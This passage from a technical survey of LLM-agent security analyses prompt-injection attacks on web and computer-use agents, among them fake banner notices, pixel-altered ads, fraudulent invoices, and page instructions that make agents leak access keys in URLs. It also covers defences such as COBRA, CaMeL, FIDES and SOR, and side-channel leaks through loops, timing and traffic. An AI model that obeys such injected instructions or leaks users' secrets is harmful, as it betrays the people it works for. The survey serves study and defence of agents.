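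The second attack alters only the pixels of a banner on the page. On a drugs.com page, it led UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model for computer use, to click the link for a particular drug instead of the natural products database the plan called for. The model also gave a plausible reason for its choice. The attack required access to the model's internals. It was demonstrated on one page and one model, which shows that it is possible but gives little idea of how often it would work.

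Two checks were tried on the quarantined model's answers. In the first, another model checks whether the answer is consistent with the Document Object Model (DOM), the page's own structured description. The second adds an independent model that compares the answer with the screenshot.

| Check | Attack in the test | Attacks flagged | False alarms on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the DOM | fake notice in a static banner | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
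| DOM check plus a second model viewing the screen | fake notice in an HTML5 banner | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The DOM check can work on static Google banners because the DOM places them in a frame marked as an advertisement. An HTML5 banner lets the advertiser write page code, so the fake appears in the DOM as a cookie notice. The paper's main text describes the check as blocking the static-banner attack, but the check flagged the attack in only six of ten runs (95% confidence interval about 26% to 88%).

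Nearly all the false alarms were real cookie notices. The researchers had told the checkers to look specifically for attacks in advertising banners, and they found that checking more widely caused more benign tasks to fail. Adding both checks raised token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent. The altered-pixel banner evaded both checks because the model's answer matched the instruction and the page looked normal.

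Some of the fake notices failed simply because the plan specified a button, and an advertiser can't put a real button in a static banner. Asking the quarantined model narrower questions may therefore be an easy way to prevent some of these attacks.

### What CFI still rules out

Foerster and colleagues argue that CFI is still worth having because it confines attackers to actions the plan already contains. They rank the attacker's goals by what each one requires. Sending the agent to a hostile site, or into a dead end so that the task fails, requires one false answer to a routine question. Diverting a bank transfer requires a plan that already makes a transfer, a user who is logged in at the time, and at least two false answers that agree with each other, for instance about the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something.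 Other defences can also use the written plan.

This ranking seems right when the attacker is an outsider, but it understates the risk when the attacker is already a party to the transaction. Acme doesn't need to divert the payment, because the plan already names Acme as the payee. It only needs one false number. Having a person approve the plan beforehand also helps less in practice than in principle if the plan is more than 200 lines long, with many of them for fallbacks.

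### COBRA's limits on each branch

In COBRA, the system from Zingrillo and colleagues, the planner writes the program from the request and from descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved. Ordinary code then extracts the program's branches. In a second call, still before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner specifies which destinations and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. If a security-critical value has no authorised source, COBRA asks the user for it before the run starts.

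During the run, the quarantined model must return values of a declared type, and ordinary code evaluates the branch condition. The chosen branch's limits then apply until execution leaves it, along with the limits of any enclosing branch. Two proxies check outgoing operations against these limits. One inspects web requests, including those triggered by clicks, and the other inspects calls to MCP tools. If a branch permits a price of $40, the proxy blocks a request with $80 in the price field. Checking the request avoids the ambiguity of `click(x, y)`, because the request specifies a site, an operation and often the data.

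The design should stop the fake cookie notice, since the attacker's site would not normally be among the permitted hosts. The drug link is harder to stop because both links lead to the same site. COBRA could tell the links apart only with an approved sitemap, which describes the site's operations, and a limit that distinguished the two pages.

COBRA would probably pay Acme's split invoices too. The user authorised payment of any total under £500, and £499 is within that limit. To catch the problem, the planner would have to require that each invoice match a purchase order or some other trusted record. COBRA can enforce such a requirement, but only if the planner specifies it.

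The proxies don't cover screen actions that send no web request, such as saving a file to disk, and they can't check the meaning of free text. Some important values never reach them either. For example, when a checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review can imitate the shop's price.

Websites rarely publish sitemaps, and the planner can't set a limit on a field that the sitemap omits. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a tool that drafts sitemaps by crawling websites. Without human correction, its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks from one benchmark and 18 of 26 from another.

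### What STEER-Bench measures

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on STEER-Bench, a benchmark they built with 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to drug dosages. Some tasks run in several configurations, which gives 199 attack cases. They compared COBRA with an agent in the ordinary loop and with the planner-and-quarantine design from Foerster and colleagues. No attack succeeded against COBRA with every check on. The last column below shows its results with the check relevant to each row turned off.

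| What the attack attempts | Cases | Ordinary loop | Planner and quarantine | COBRA, one check off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a value in a permitted request | 26 | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Redirect a request to another host or operation | 24 | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Make an unauthorised MCP call | 15 | not run | not run | 67% |
| Move an operation between web and MCP | 72 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Supply a value that needs a trusted source | 33 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
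| Alter an approved description | 5 | not run | not run | 80% |
| Add an action outside the plan ("CFI") | 9 | 89% | 89% | 67% |
| Use permissions from an earlier branch | 10 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Break a limit inside nested branches | 5 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| All | 199 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 87.6% |

COBRA kept 97% of the planner-and-quarantine design's benign utility and wrongly blocked four of 138 benign cases. Both systems plan without seeing the screen, so this comparison doesn't measure how much that reduces utility. On 361 everyday computer tasks, COBRA with Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles completed 38.8%, while the same model in the ordinary loop completed 51.0%. The 89.5% figure comes from a design without labels or policies, so it isn't a result for CaMeL with both.

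The baseline averages in the table are based on less data than they appear to be. Only 74 of the 199 cases could run on the two baselines, but the averages match those obtained by weighting each suite's rate by its full size, 179 cases in all. If each of the 74 cases ran once on each baseline, the rounded percentages imply that they included only nine of the 72 cases in the web-and-MCP suite, even though that suite has 40% of the weight. The baselines clearly failed against most of the attacks, but their exact rates are uncertain.

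The benchmark behind COBRA's 0% attack success rate counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the constraints in force at that point, and COBRA's own planner writes those constraints. Acme's £499 invoices, for example, would not count as attacks. The result is therefore good evidence that the proxies enforce the rules they receive, but much weaker evidence that the rules cover everything the user would object to.

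In the runs with one check turned off, between 55% and 100% of the attacks in each suite succeeded, which shows that the attacks could work. But the attackers could not adapt to the plan. Under COBRA's threat model, they may know how the system works but cannot inspect the plan for a given task, whereas the attacker in Foerster and colleagues' study could roughly predict it.

The nine cases in the "CFI" row use poisoned content to try to introduce an action outside the plan, which the planner-and-quarantine design should prevent. Yet the attacks succeeded against it in eight of the nine cases (89%), the same rate as against the ordinary loop. The same design blocked all 51 injections from OS-Harm, a result Zingrillo and colleagues attribute to the separation of planning from reading. They don't explain the discrepancy.

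The 89% may come from what counts as an action. STEER-Bench looks at web requests and tool calls, so if a poisoned page turns a planned click into an unplanned request, that could count as an action outside the plan. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, a planned upvote similarly became a downvote. The last column is consistent with this explanation. With the plan boundary off and its other checks on, COBRA let through 67% of the attacks, fewer than the baseline that had the boundary but none of those checks. However, a fault in the baseline's implementation could also have produced the 89%, and the paper reports no test that would separate the two explanations. The row therefore isn't good evidence that a properly enforced plan lets in new actions. Leaving it out barely changes the 89.5% average.

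### Text that misleads the reader

Chow and colleagues classify summarising product reviews as "Safe with Influence". The plan can fix every website operation in advance, but a model still has to interpret reviews written by strangers, and those reviews affect its answer.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a position paper, call the missing property judgment integrity. Let q be the user's query, d the untrusted document and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Their condition is

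```
J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)   for every task-irrelevant change δ
```

where d ⊕ δ is the document after the change. If the writers of a submitted paper add a line calling it the best work in its field, an agent reviewing the paper should give it the same score as before. Qu and colleagues conclude that CaMeL doesn't enforce this, because its guarantees concern tool calls and a biased review needs no unauthorised call. They do credit CaMeL with full data-flow integrity, but their definition concerns where data may go and leaves out which branch runs.

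Judgment integrity would be hard to enforce, since someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant. It also doesn't cover plain lies. Raising an invoice total from £300 to £499 is a relevant change because it would change a competent reader's answer, so the agent's answer should change too.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes auditing the agent's output. In its example, a PDF contains a line that looks like a system notice and says to forward the file to an outside address. The agent repeats the line in its summary, and an employee may act on it. The audit would scan each response for such phrases, suspicious links and contradictions with the task before the user sees it. In support, the paper cites accuracy above 90% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. MNLI doesn't test against attackers, so the figure is a poor guide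 to how the audit would perform against them. Like other filters, the audit is weak against attackers who keep trying, and a plausible falsehood in ordinary prose would give it little to detect.

A false summary can also lead the user to change data that the policies treat as trusted. Suppose the user asks for a summary of recent emails about Acme, and the summary repeats a fraudster's claim that Acme has changed banks. The interpreter labels the claim as coming from an outside email and could display that source beside the text, but it can't check whether the claim is true. If the user believes it and updates the saved payees, the next plan's call to `saved_payee("Acme")` returns the fraudster's account with a trusted label, and the policy approves the payment.

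## Secrets revealed by loops, errors and branches

The attacks so far put false information into an agent. An agent can also let true information out, even when the plan is sound, the interpreter is correct and no tool call contains a secret. Suppose the user now types, "Add up our unpaid euro invoices in pounds. If they come to more than £10,000, book a call with our accountant. Save the total, and get me today's dollar rate too." The planner writes:

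```
1  unpaid = unpaid_invoices(currency="EUR")
2  total  = 0
3  for inv in unpaid:
4      total = total + inv.amount * exchange_rate("EUR", "GBP")
5  if total > 10000:
6      book_call("accountant")
7  save_report(total)
8  dollar = exchange_rate("USD", "GBP")
```

Only the firm's staff may read the invoices, so `unpaid` and `total` carry that restriction in their labels. The exchange rates come from a public website. The accountant works outside the firm and takes bookings through an online service. In this example, the policy allows a call if the recipient may read every argument. All the calls in this plan pass, because the currency names and the word "accountant" come from the user's request, which anyone may read here, and the total goes only to the firm's own drive.

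But the exchange-rate site receives one request for the euro rate for every unpaid invoice. An operator who knows roughly what the plan does can count these requests in the server log and work out how many invoices the firm hasn't paid. Tallam and Miller list loop counts, errors and timing among the signals that can reveal a secret without breaking any of CaMeL's policies.

Errors can reveal a secret to the same operator. Suppose the accounts software raises an error whenever the plan reads the amount of a disputed invoice. The run stops on line 4, and the dollar request that normally comes last never arrives. An operator who knows the usual pattern and what causes the error can infer that the firm is disputing an invoice.

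The branch on line 5 decides whether the agent contacts the booking service. The user wants the accountant, but not the company that runs the booking service, to know that the total is over £10,000. If that company knows the firm's rule, it can work this out from whether the agent contacts it. The firm's internet provider can also see which sites the agent contacts, as it could with the bank and the mail server in the earlier invoice example.

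All three leaks are implicit flows. The run stays on a permitted path each time, so control-flow integrity (CFI) holds while confidentiality noninterference fails.

An agent can reveal just as much by what it leaves undone. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), an outsider asked a personal agent to tidy a shared page that mixed true and invented facts about somebody. The agent deleted the entries that didn't match its confidential records, leaving only the true ones, so it revealed private facts without writing any down. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack had a 34.7% leak rate against an agent with an earlier privacy defence.

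### How much one run can reveal

An observer who can tell k outcomes of a run apart learns at most log₂(k) bits from it, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Over n runs there are kⁿ possible sequences of outcomes, which gives the second bound:

```
one run:  at most log₂(k) bits
n runs:   at most log₂(kⁿ) = n · log₂(k) bits
```

If the firm can have 0 to 15 unpaid euro invoices, the exchange-rate site can receive 0 to 15 euro requests. With 16 possible counts, one run reveals up to log₂(16) = 4 bits. Nine requests, for example, stand for the binary number 1001. The site's operator can also recognise a count of zero, because the dollar request still arrives and shows that the agent ran. An observer who could only tell "none" from "some" would learn at most 1 bit.

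A run reveals the full 4 bits to the site only if all 16 counts are equally likely. If the firm has no unpaid euro invoices on half the days, and the other 15 counts are equally likely, a run reveals about 3 bits on average. Five daily runs reveal at most 20 bits, and far fewer if the count hardly changes during the week.

These bounds apply to the average leak, and a rare outcome can reveal far more. Suppose an error occurs for only one of a thousand equally likely values of a secret. The average leak is then about 0.01 bits per run, but a run that stops with the error identifies the value exactly, revealing about 10 bits.

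CFI limits how far an outsider can exploit these leaks, because the outsider can't write the loop. Reading a 128-bit key at 4 bits per run would take at least 32 runs, each exposing a different part of the key, and an honest planner wouldn't normally write such plans. The protection is weaker if the quarantined model supplies the number of iterations. If that model has read both a secret and an outsider's email, an injection in the email can make the number depend on the secret in a way the outsider chose. As with an `if`, ordinary tracking doesn't check the number's label when the loop starts.

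### Strict tracking

Strict tracking, which CaMeL offers as a STRICT mode, gives a label to the current position in the plan as well as to each value. Everything inside a branch or loop then inherits the label of its condition. This context label is usually written pc, for "program counter":

```
on entering a branch or loop:   pc := pc ⊔ label(condition)
at a call inside it:            label(call) = pc ⊔ label(arguments)
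where the paths rejoin:         pc := its value before the branch or loop
```

In Garby and colleagues' formal model of CaMeL, the context label, like a value's label, consists of a set of sources and a set of permitted readers. *Filament* (2026) applies the idea more strictly to ordinary Rust programs. It accepts only functions without side effects inside a branch or loop that depends on a secret, and needs no extra checks if the condition is public. An agent's interpreter can be more lenient and allow a call if the call's combined label includes the recipient among its permitted readers.

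The table shows how this more lenient rule treats each outgoing call in the euro plan, taking each call by itself.

| Line | Who may read the context | Ordinary tracking | Strict tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, euro rate | the firm's staff, because of `unpaid` | allows | blocks |
| 6, call with the accountant | the firm's staff, because of `total` | allows | blocks |
| 7, save the report | anyone | allows | allows |
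| 8, dollar rate | anyone | allows | allows |

Blocking line 4 stops the site from counting invoices, but the task needs those exchange rates. Line 6 contacts the accountant in exactly the case the user asked for. The interpreter can't distinguish this intended disclosure from an accidental one, because in both cases a restricted value determines whether an outside request is made.

Strict tracking also affects integrity. In the first invoice plan, the branch depends on the untrusted total, so both `pay` and `forward` inherit an untrusted label. The policies require a trusted account number and a trusted recipient, so both checks would fail, and the interpreter would have to ask the user about every invoice Acme sent. This would protect against branch steering if the user looked closely each time, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation prompts lead to fatigue.

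How much strict tracking blocks depends on where the context label ends. For compiled programs, *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (2026) removes a condition's label at the first point that every path from the branch must pass through. Under this rule, the loop's label in the euro plan ends at line 5 and the branch's label at line 7. An interpreter that kept the labels until the end of the plan would also block the dollar request. This gradual spread of restrictions is called label creep.

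An interpreter can also miss a leak by labelling only the branch that runs. Suppose a plan sets `urgent` to "no", changes it to "yes" if the total exceeds £10,000, and then publishes it. If the branch runs, `urgent` takes the total's restricted label and the interpreter blocks publication. If the branch doesn't run, `urgent` keeps its public label, so the interpreter publishes "no" and readers learn that the total is £10,000 or less. *Securing P4 Programs by Information Flow Control* (2025) describes this problem in programs for network switches and solves it by joining the labels from both branches, even if one does nothing. A plan's interpreter could do the same by finding every variable that the skipped branch would have changed.

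### Runs that stop early

Removing the context label at line 7 is safe only if the run reaches that line whatever the secret is. Strict tracking can break this condition if the interpreter ends the run whenever it blocks a call. If the firm has no unpaid euro invoices, the loop never runs, and the dollar request reaches the exchange-rate site. If the firm has at least one, the interpreter blocks the call at line 4 and ends the run, so the site receives nothing. A site operator who expects a request every morning can therefore learn whether the firm has any unpaid euro invoices. Strict tracking has reduced the leak from up to 4 bits to 1 bit.

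The same thing happens if a calculation crashes or never finishes for certain values of a secret. Asking the user instead of ending the run helps only partly, because later calls may still not happen if the user refuses, and even an approval causes a delay that an outside observer may notice.

Checking the plan before it runs prevents the part of this leak that comes from blocking, because the decision to block then depends on the plan and its labels, not on the secret's value. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents such a system, TACIT, in which the agent writes code in Scala. The compiler rejects any code that handles classified data and also tries to print, write files or use the network. A similar check would reject the euro plan's loop every time, whether there were no invoices or 15. The user would get no total from that version of the plan, but the rejection would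 reveal nothing to the site. Code that passes the check could still crash for some values of the secret, so the runtime would have to keep such failures from affecting later public calls.

### What FIDES proves

FIDES doesn't claim to stop implicit flows. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers only direct flows of data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets, written d₁ =_L d₂. Let g summarise what the tool calls on one particular path do to the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

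```
for every path g taken from d₁, and every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂:   g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)
```

Explicit secrecy is tested by replaying the steps the agent took with different secrets. The test doesn't cover whether those secrets would have led the agent to take different steps. Suppose an agent makes one euro request for each of seven unpaid invoices. Replaying those seven requests on data with three invoices has the same public effect, so explicit secrecy holds. But if the agent actually ran on that data, it would make only three requests, and the difference would be visible to the site.

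The proof assumes that the language model is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. It also assumes correct labels, a policy that stops restricted arguments from reaching public places, and a complete account of what each tool may read and write. The adversary in the proof sees every change to public data but no side channels. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions.

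They rejected noninterference as too restrictive because it would in effect ban tools that may write public data from running after any tool that may read secrets. This objection is reasonable for an agent loop, where each choice can depend on everything the planner has read. It is weaker for a plan fixed in advance, because the interpreter can determine where the branches rejoin and allow a call such as the one on line 8.

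The type labels in FIDES limit how much information each answer can carry, but not the total across answers. Joining two Boolean labels produces another Boolean label, even though two Boolean answers can carry 2 bits, so the n · log₂(k) bound still applies if a policy accepts each Boolean. In the benchmark runs, Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted tool results from the planner and relied on the policies to protect confidential ones. The planner could therefore read confidential data directly and base its choices on it.

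Other researchers try to measure whether one piece of text influenced a later action. *Information Flow Control* (Storek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating an upper limit, in bits, on how much a passage affects a model's output. This could show how strongly a loop count from the quarantined model depends on a secret. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests a tracker called NeuroTaint, which detected 37 of 40 implicit control-flow cases but also raised a false alarm in all 14 control cases where several sources merely covered overlapping topics. Neither method determines whether an outsider can see the resulting action.

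FlowSeal, a defence built by Shim and colleagues, treats anything an agent writes after reading a protected record as possibly derived from that record. A separate language model then compares each outgoing message with the protected records and decides whether to release it. FlowSeal reduced the leak rate of the tidying attack from 34.7% to 0% in the live test. In simulations across eight attacks, it leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items and completed 72.4% of benign tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The proof of confidentiality does not cover cases where the separate model wrongly approves a message, so the guarantee depends partly on that model's accuracy.

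### What a web agent's clicks reveal

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a website can learn from the links an agent chooses. The paper calls these signals behavioural covert channels. The attacker runs a website and can add a reference link to a page that the agent visits during its task. The attacker sees only the requests to their own website and doesn't know the user's question. None of the agent's requests has to contain private information.

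In one example, a user asks why influenza can be more severe than COVID-19 in children. The agent follows the added link and finds two references, one on clinical outcomes and one on biological mechanisms. It picks the one on mechanisms, and on the next page it picks immune response over pathogenesis. The site's operator can infer from these choices roughly what the agent is looking for.

The researchers compared six signals in a simpler test with four possible topics, exactly one of which matched what the agent needed.

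| Signal | Most bits per signal | Trials with a signal | Topic identified, when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent requests | 2 | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether a request arrives | 1 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests arrive | 2 | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order of three requests | 2.6 | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data the agent fetches | 2 | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| When the request arrives | 2 | 87.3% | 58.6% |

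An attacker may learn much less than the log₂(k) bound allows. If the wrong readings are spread evenly over the other three topics, the choice of link reveals about 1.6 bits and the number of requests about 0.7. Adding options doesn't necessarily help the attacker. With 16 links, the bound rose to 4 bits but accuracy fell to 50%, which leaves about 1 bit under the same assumption.

For this reason the full attack, SNOOP, uses a series of narrow questions. It starts with broad subjects, refines whichever one the agent chooses, and saves its progress between visits. Liang and colleagues tried it on four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, with three models each. They used 500 questions from Stack Exchange and 378 turns of conversation from 26 user profiles. SNOOP needed about 6.5 pages of links per Stack Exchange question. If each page had four links, the agent's choices would reveal at most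 13 bits, enough to distinguish about 8,000 possibilities but far too few to recover a question word for word.

The main results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of recovered items that are correct with the share of correct items the attack recovered. SNOOP scored 0.89 on the concepts in the Stack Exchange questions and 0.80 on facts about the users in the conversations. The Stack Exchange score excludes the roughly 6% of trials in which the attack obtained no usable series of choices. In a separate test on Codex that counted failures as zero, the score was 0.81. It fell to 0.10 when the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones, which is good evidence that the choices carried the information.

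The setting favoured the attacker. The researchers used preliminary runs to find which pages the agents visited early, and put the link on 2,600 of them. A real attacker would have to get links onto pages that the target happened to visit. The attack also worked less well on some subjects, with a score of 0.63 for technology questions compared with 0.93 for finance.

Four existing defences made almost no difference. The last row of the table is the researchers' own defence, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR).

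| Defence | What it does | Concepts in questions | Facts about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Spotlighting | marks web text as data | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Firewalls | filter what enters and leaves the tools | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Task Shield | checks that each call serves the task | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| FIDES | checks labels before outgoing calls | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| SOR | fetches every link, then chooses locally | 0.39 | 0.39 |

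The FIDES result is consistent with its formal guarantee, since explicit secrecy doesn't cover the choice of path. But the test used Liang and colleagues' implementation of FIDES, which labelled the user's question confidential, whereas Costa and colleagues treat user messages as public by default. Under the original rules, an address that the planner wrote after reading a confidential question would also be confidential, and FIDES would block the request. If the planner instead picked a variable holding a link from a public page, the link would stay public and the request would go through. Liang and colleagues don't explain which of these happened in their implementation.

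All four agents ran the ordinary loop, so the scores don't measure CaMeL or any other fixed-plan agent. A fixed plan without a step for following extra links would never reach the attacker's site. The leak could return if a plan had the quarantined model open whichever of k links best matched a private question. A plan with d such steps could reveal at most d · log₂(k) bits, and its author would know d in advance.

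### A secret in the address

A direct leak is much easier to catch with labels. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that automatically preview a web page when a user asks for a summary. The page's title, description or text contained an instruction to send a secret, such as an access key, as part of a web address. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the leak. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

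Some attacks split the secret into four pieces and told the agent to send each piece in a separate request. A filter that looks for complete keys is less likely to catch this. Splitting doesn't help against labels, because every piece derives from the same secret and keeps the secret's list of permitted readers. The attacker's server isn't on that list, so the interpreter would block even a four-character piece. A fixed plan would normally stop the attack earlier, since it wouldn't contain the extra requests. Lan and colleagues recommend tracking where data came from, but they didn't test a system that does so.

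The 88.1% figure is a poor guide to how newer models behave. The researchers put the secret directly in the model's context and gave the model a minimal system prompt. Liang and colleagues tried a similar direct attack on their newer agents and succeeded in only 0.38% of trials. The same agents still leaked a lot through the links they chose, which doesn't require a model to obey a suspicious instruction. Better resistance to injections is therefore unlikely to stop implicit flows.

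### Capped loops, batched calls and errors returned as values

Tallam and Miller propose three changes to plans and tools that would reduce these leaks without requiring strict tracking everywhere. They report no tests of these changes, but the bound gives a good idea of what each could achieve.

A cap of c on the number of requests leaves c + 1 possible counts, so a run can still reveal up to log₂(c + 1) bits. Lowering the cap in the euro plan from 15 to 7 reduces the maximum leak only from 4 bits to 3, and the agent would no longer process every invoice on a busy day. Always making 15 requests would hide the real number completely if the extra requests looked the same as the real ones. This is feasible for exchange rates but not for payments or emails, because a dummy call would have real effects.

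Returning errors as values keeps the run going. If an invoice is disputed, line 4 would receive a result marked as failed, and the plan would continue to the dollar request. The result needs the secret's label whether it succeeded or failed, for the same reason that `urgent` needed a restricted label in both cases. If the plan then skips an email whenever it finds a failure, the branch leaks the information. This is still an improvement, because strict tracking can check a branch but not a sudden stop. The change doesn't cover crashes in the interpreter itself or runs that exceed a time limit.

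Batching replaces many calls with one, and the euro plan needs very little of it because all the invoices use the same rate. The planner can request that rate once, before line 1, along with the dollar rate. The site then receives the same two requests every day, before the plan reads any invoice, so a later error can't affect them. Strict tracking would allow both requests. Where the task permits it, putting public calls first probably adds the least overhead of these remedies, but it would not remove the branch to the accountant.

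Some calls do need private details, such as a separate tracking number for each parcel, so the planner can't schedule them before the secret is read. SOR gives a rough idea of the overhead of hiding choices in such cases. It downloads everything a page links to, lets the agent choose from local copies, and mixes any further page requests with random ones. With SOR, agents fetched 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages and used 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens.

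On Stack Exchange questions, SOR cut the share of the attacker's guessed concepts that were correct from 0.87 to 0.29, but the attack still recovered 0.91 of the true concepts, compared with 0.92 without SOR. An attacker who watched the same user for long enough might be able to separate recurring interests from random decoys. Batching can also reveal roughly how many secret items there are if the batch contains one entry for each, because a longer list makes a larger request and encryption doesn't normally hide a request's size.

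## Secrets revealed by timing and network traffic

Suppose a plan gets the dollar rate from a public website, has the quarantined model summarise a confidential contract, and then gets the euro rate from the same site. Both requests contain only public data, and the plan makes them whatever the contract says, so strict tracking allows them. But the site's operator can measure the time between them, which reveals something about the contract's length because the model takes longer to summarise a long contract than a short one.

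The interpreter can't label this signal, because the gap isn't a value in the plan. Its length depends on the model provider's queue, the network and the processor. Even if the interpreter timed the call and labelled the result, the label would only restrict what the plan did with that number, and the second request would still arrive at the same time. Packet sizes cause a similar problem. A policy may correctly let the model provider read the contract, and encryption hides the text from everyone in between, but they can still see each packet's size, direction and time of arrival.

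Apart from the websites an agent visits, three kinds of observer could use these signals:

| Observer | What they can measure |
|---|---|
| Someone on the network path, such as an internet provider | the size, direction and time of each encrypted packet |
| Another customer of the same model service | how quickly the service answers that customer's own requests |
| Another process on the same machine | how quickly that process can use the hardware it shares with the interpreter |

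### Packet sizes and intervals in streamed replies

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the token but not its length. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of the security of hosted models, describes an attack by Weiss and colleagues, who trained a model to turn sequences of packet lengths back into text. The model reconstructed 29% of the responses from commercial assistants and inferred the topic of 55%.

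An observer who only wants to spot one topic can do so more reliably. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used packet sizes and timing to detect chosen topics, such as money laundering, in conversations with 28 models. Such conversations are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms for each real detection. With 10,000 other conversations for every target, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 100 unrelated conversations per target. At that ratio, the attack kept high precision, and for many models it found 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An observer of a large population could therefore find some of the people discussing a topic, but would miss most of them.

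McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in batches, and injecting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. They also worked with providers, which introduced initial countermeasures.

Speculative decoding adds another signal. To save time, the service drafts several tokens with a faster method, and the large model checks them all at once. Correct drafts let several tokens go out together, while wrong ones slow the model down, so predictable text arrives faster and in larger packets than surprising text. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, also on Schneier's list, tested whether an observer could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

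| Drafting scheme | Prompt identified, temperature 0.3 | Prompt identified, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

The tests used research prototypes and vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Every prompt came from the known set of 50, so the tests did not measure how often other messages would be mistaken for one of them. The researchers proposed padding packets and combining tokens from several rounds of drafting.

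*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) used similar differences in speed. Its attacks identified the topic of a conversation with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

These experiments all used chat models. The attacks would reveal less if a quarantined model could return only a number, since the reply would be a few tokens long.

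### What an agent's traffic adds

The steps an agent takes also leave a trace in its network traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier, AgentPrint, on encrypted traffic between users and hosted agents. A web search, for example, produced one burst of packets during retrieval and another during summarising, while image generation produced a wait followed by a large transfer.

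AgentPrint distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents a user was talking to, with an F1 score of 0.866. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic could also come from agents it had never seen. The researchers wrote prompts that brought out each agent's special functions, which helped the classifier. An email-writing agent leaves a much less distinctive trace when it answers a casual health question.

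The agents a person uses over time can also suggest their job. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups, and their method placed the right group among its top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users, compared with 25% by chance. The 73.9% figure covers only occupations with high exposure to language models, and accuracy fell to 58.9% when all 923 occupations were included. For 49 real participants, accuracy was 69.1%.

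Inferring what a user asked is harder than inferring which agent they used. When Liang and colleagues adapted AgentPrint to infer the category of a user's question, it was right 43% of the time for Stack Exchange questions and 16% for conversations. These results don't contradict AgentPrint's original ones, which were for a different task.

Teams of agents also produce recognisable traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic between language models and teams of two to five agents (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, 2026). The teams worked on ten categories of task, so guessing the category at random would be right 10% of the time.

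| What the observer used | Agents talk to each other directly | A central planner coordinates them |
|---|---|---|
| All features of the traffic | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| No features based on packet size or volume | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| One agent's traffic only | 66.5% | 78.0% |

Padding packets to hide their size would therefore probably leave much of the pattern in place. But the setting was easier than a real network. Every agent ran the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the observer knew all ten categories in advance, so the test didn't measure false alarms on other tasks. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on one way of coordinating the agents and tested on the other.

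### Whether two models mean more calls to observe

None of these agents combined a fixed plan with a quarantined model, so we have to infer that design's effect from how it works. In the invoice task, an agent in the ordinary loop would call its model about four times: to request the email, look up the account, make the payment and write a final answer. A CaMeL-style agent needs one call to the planner and one to the quarantined model. FIDES calls its planner again at every step and also queries the quarantined model twice, for a total of roughly eight calls. Splitting the models therefore doesn't always add observable calls, but planning step by step does.

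However, the calls may be easier to tell apart. Pouryousef and colleagues identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had produced a reply, even though two of the ten shared a base model. If the planner and the quarantined model are different models, an observer could probably tell when the agent was reading untrusted content.

Requests also leak information. When the interpreter sends Acme's email to the quarantined model, an observer can estimate the email's length from the size of the request. In Pouryousef and colleagues' chat experiments, the traffic from user to model was enough to identify a prompt's category, out of six, 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance.

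### Prompt caches that customers share

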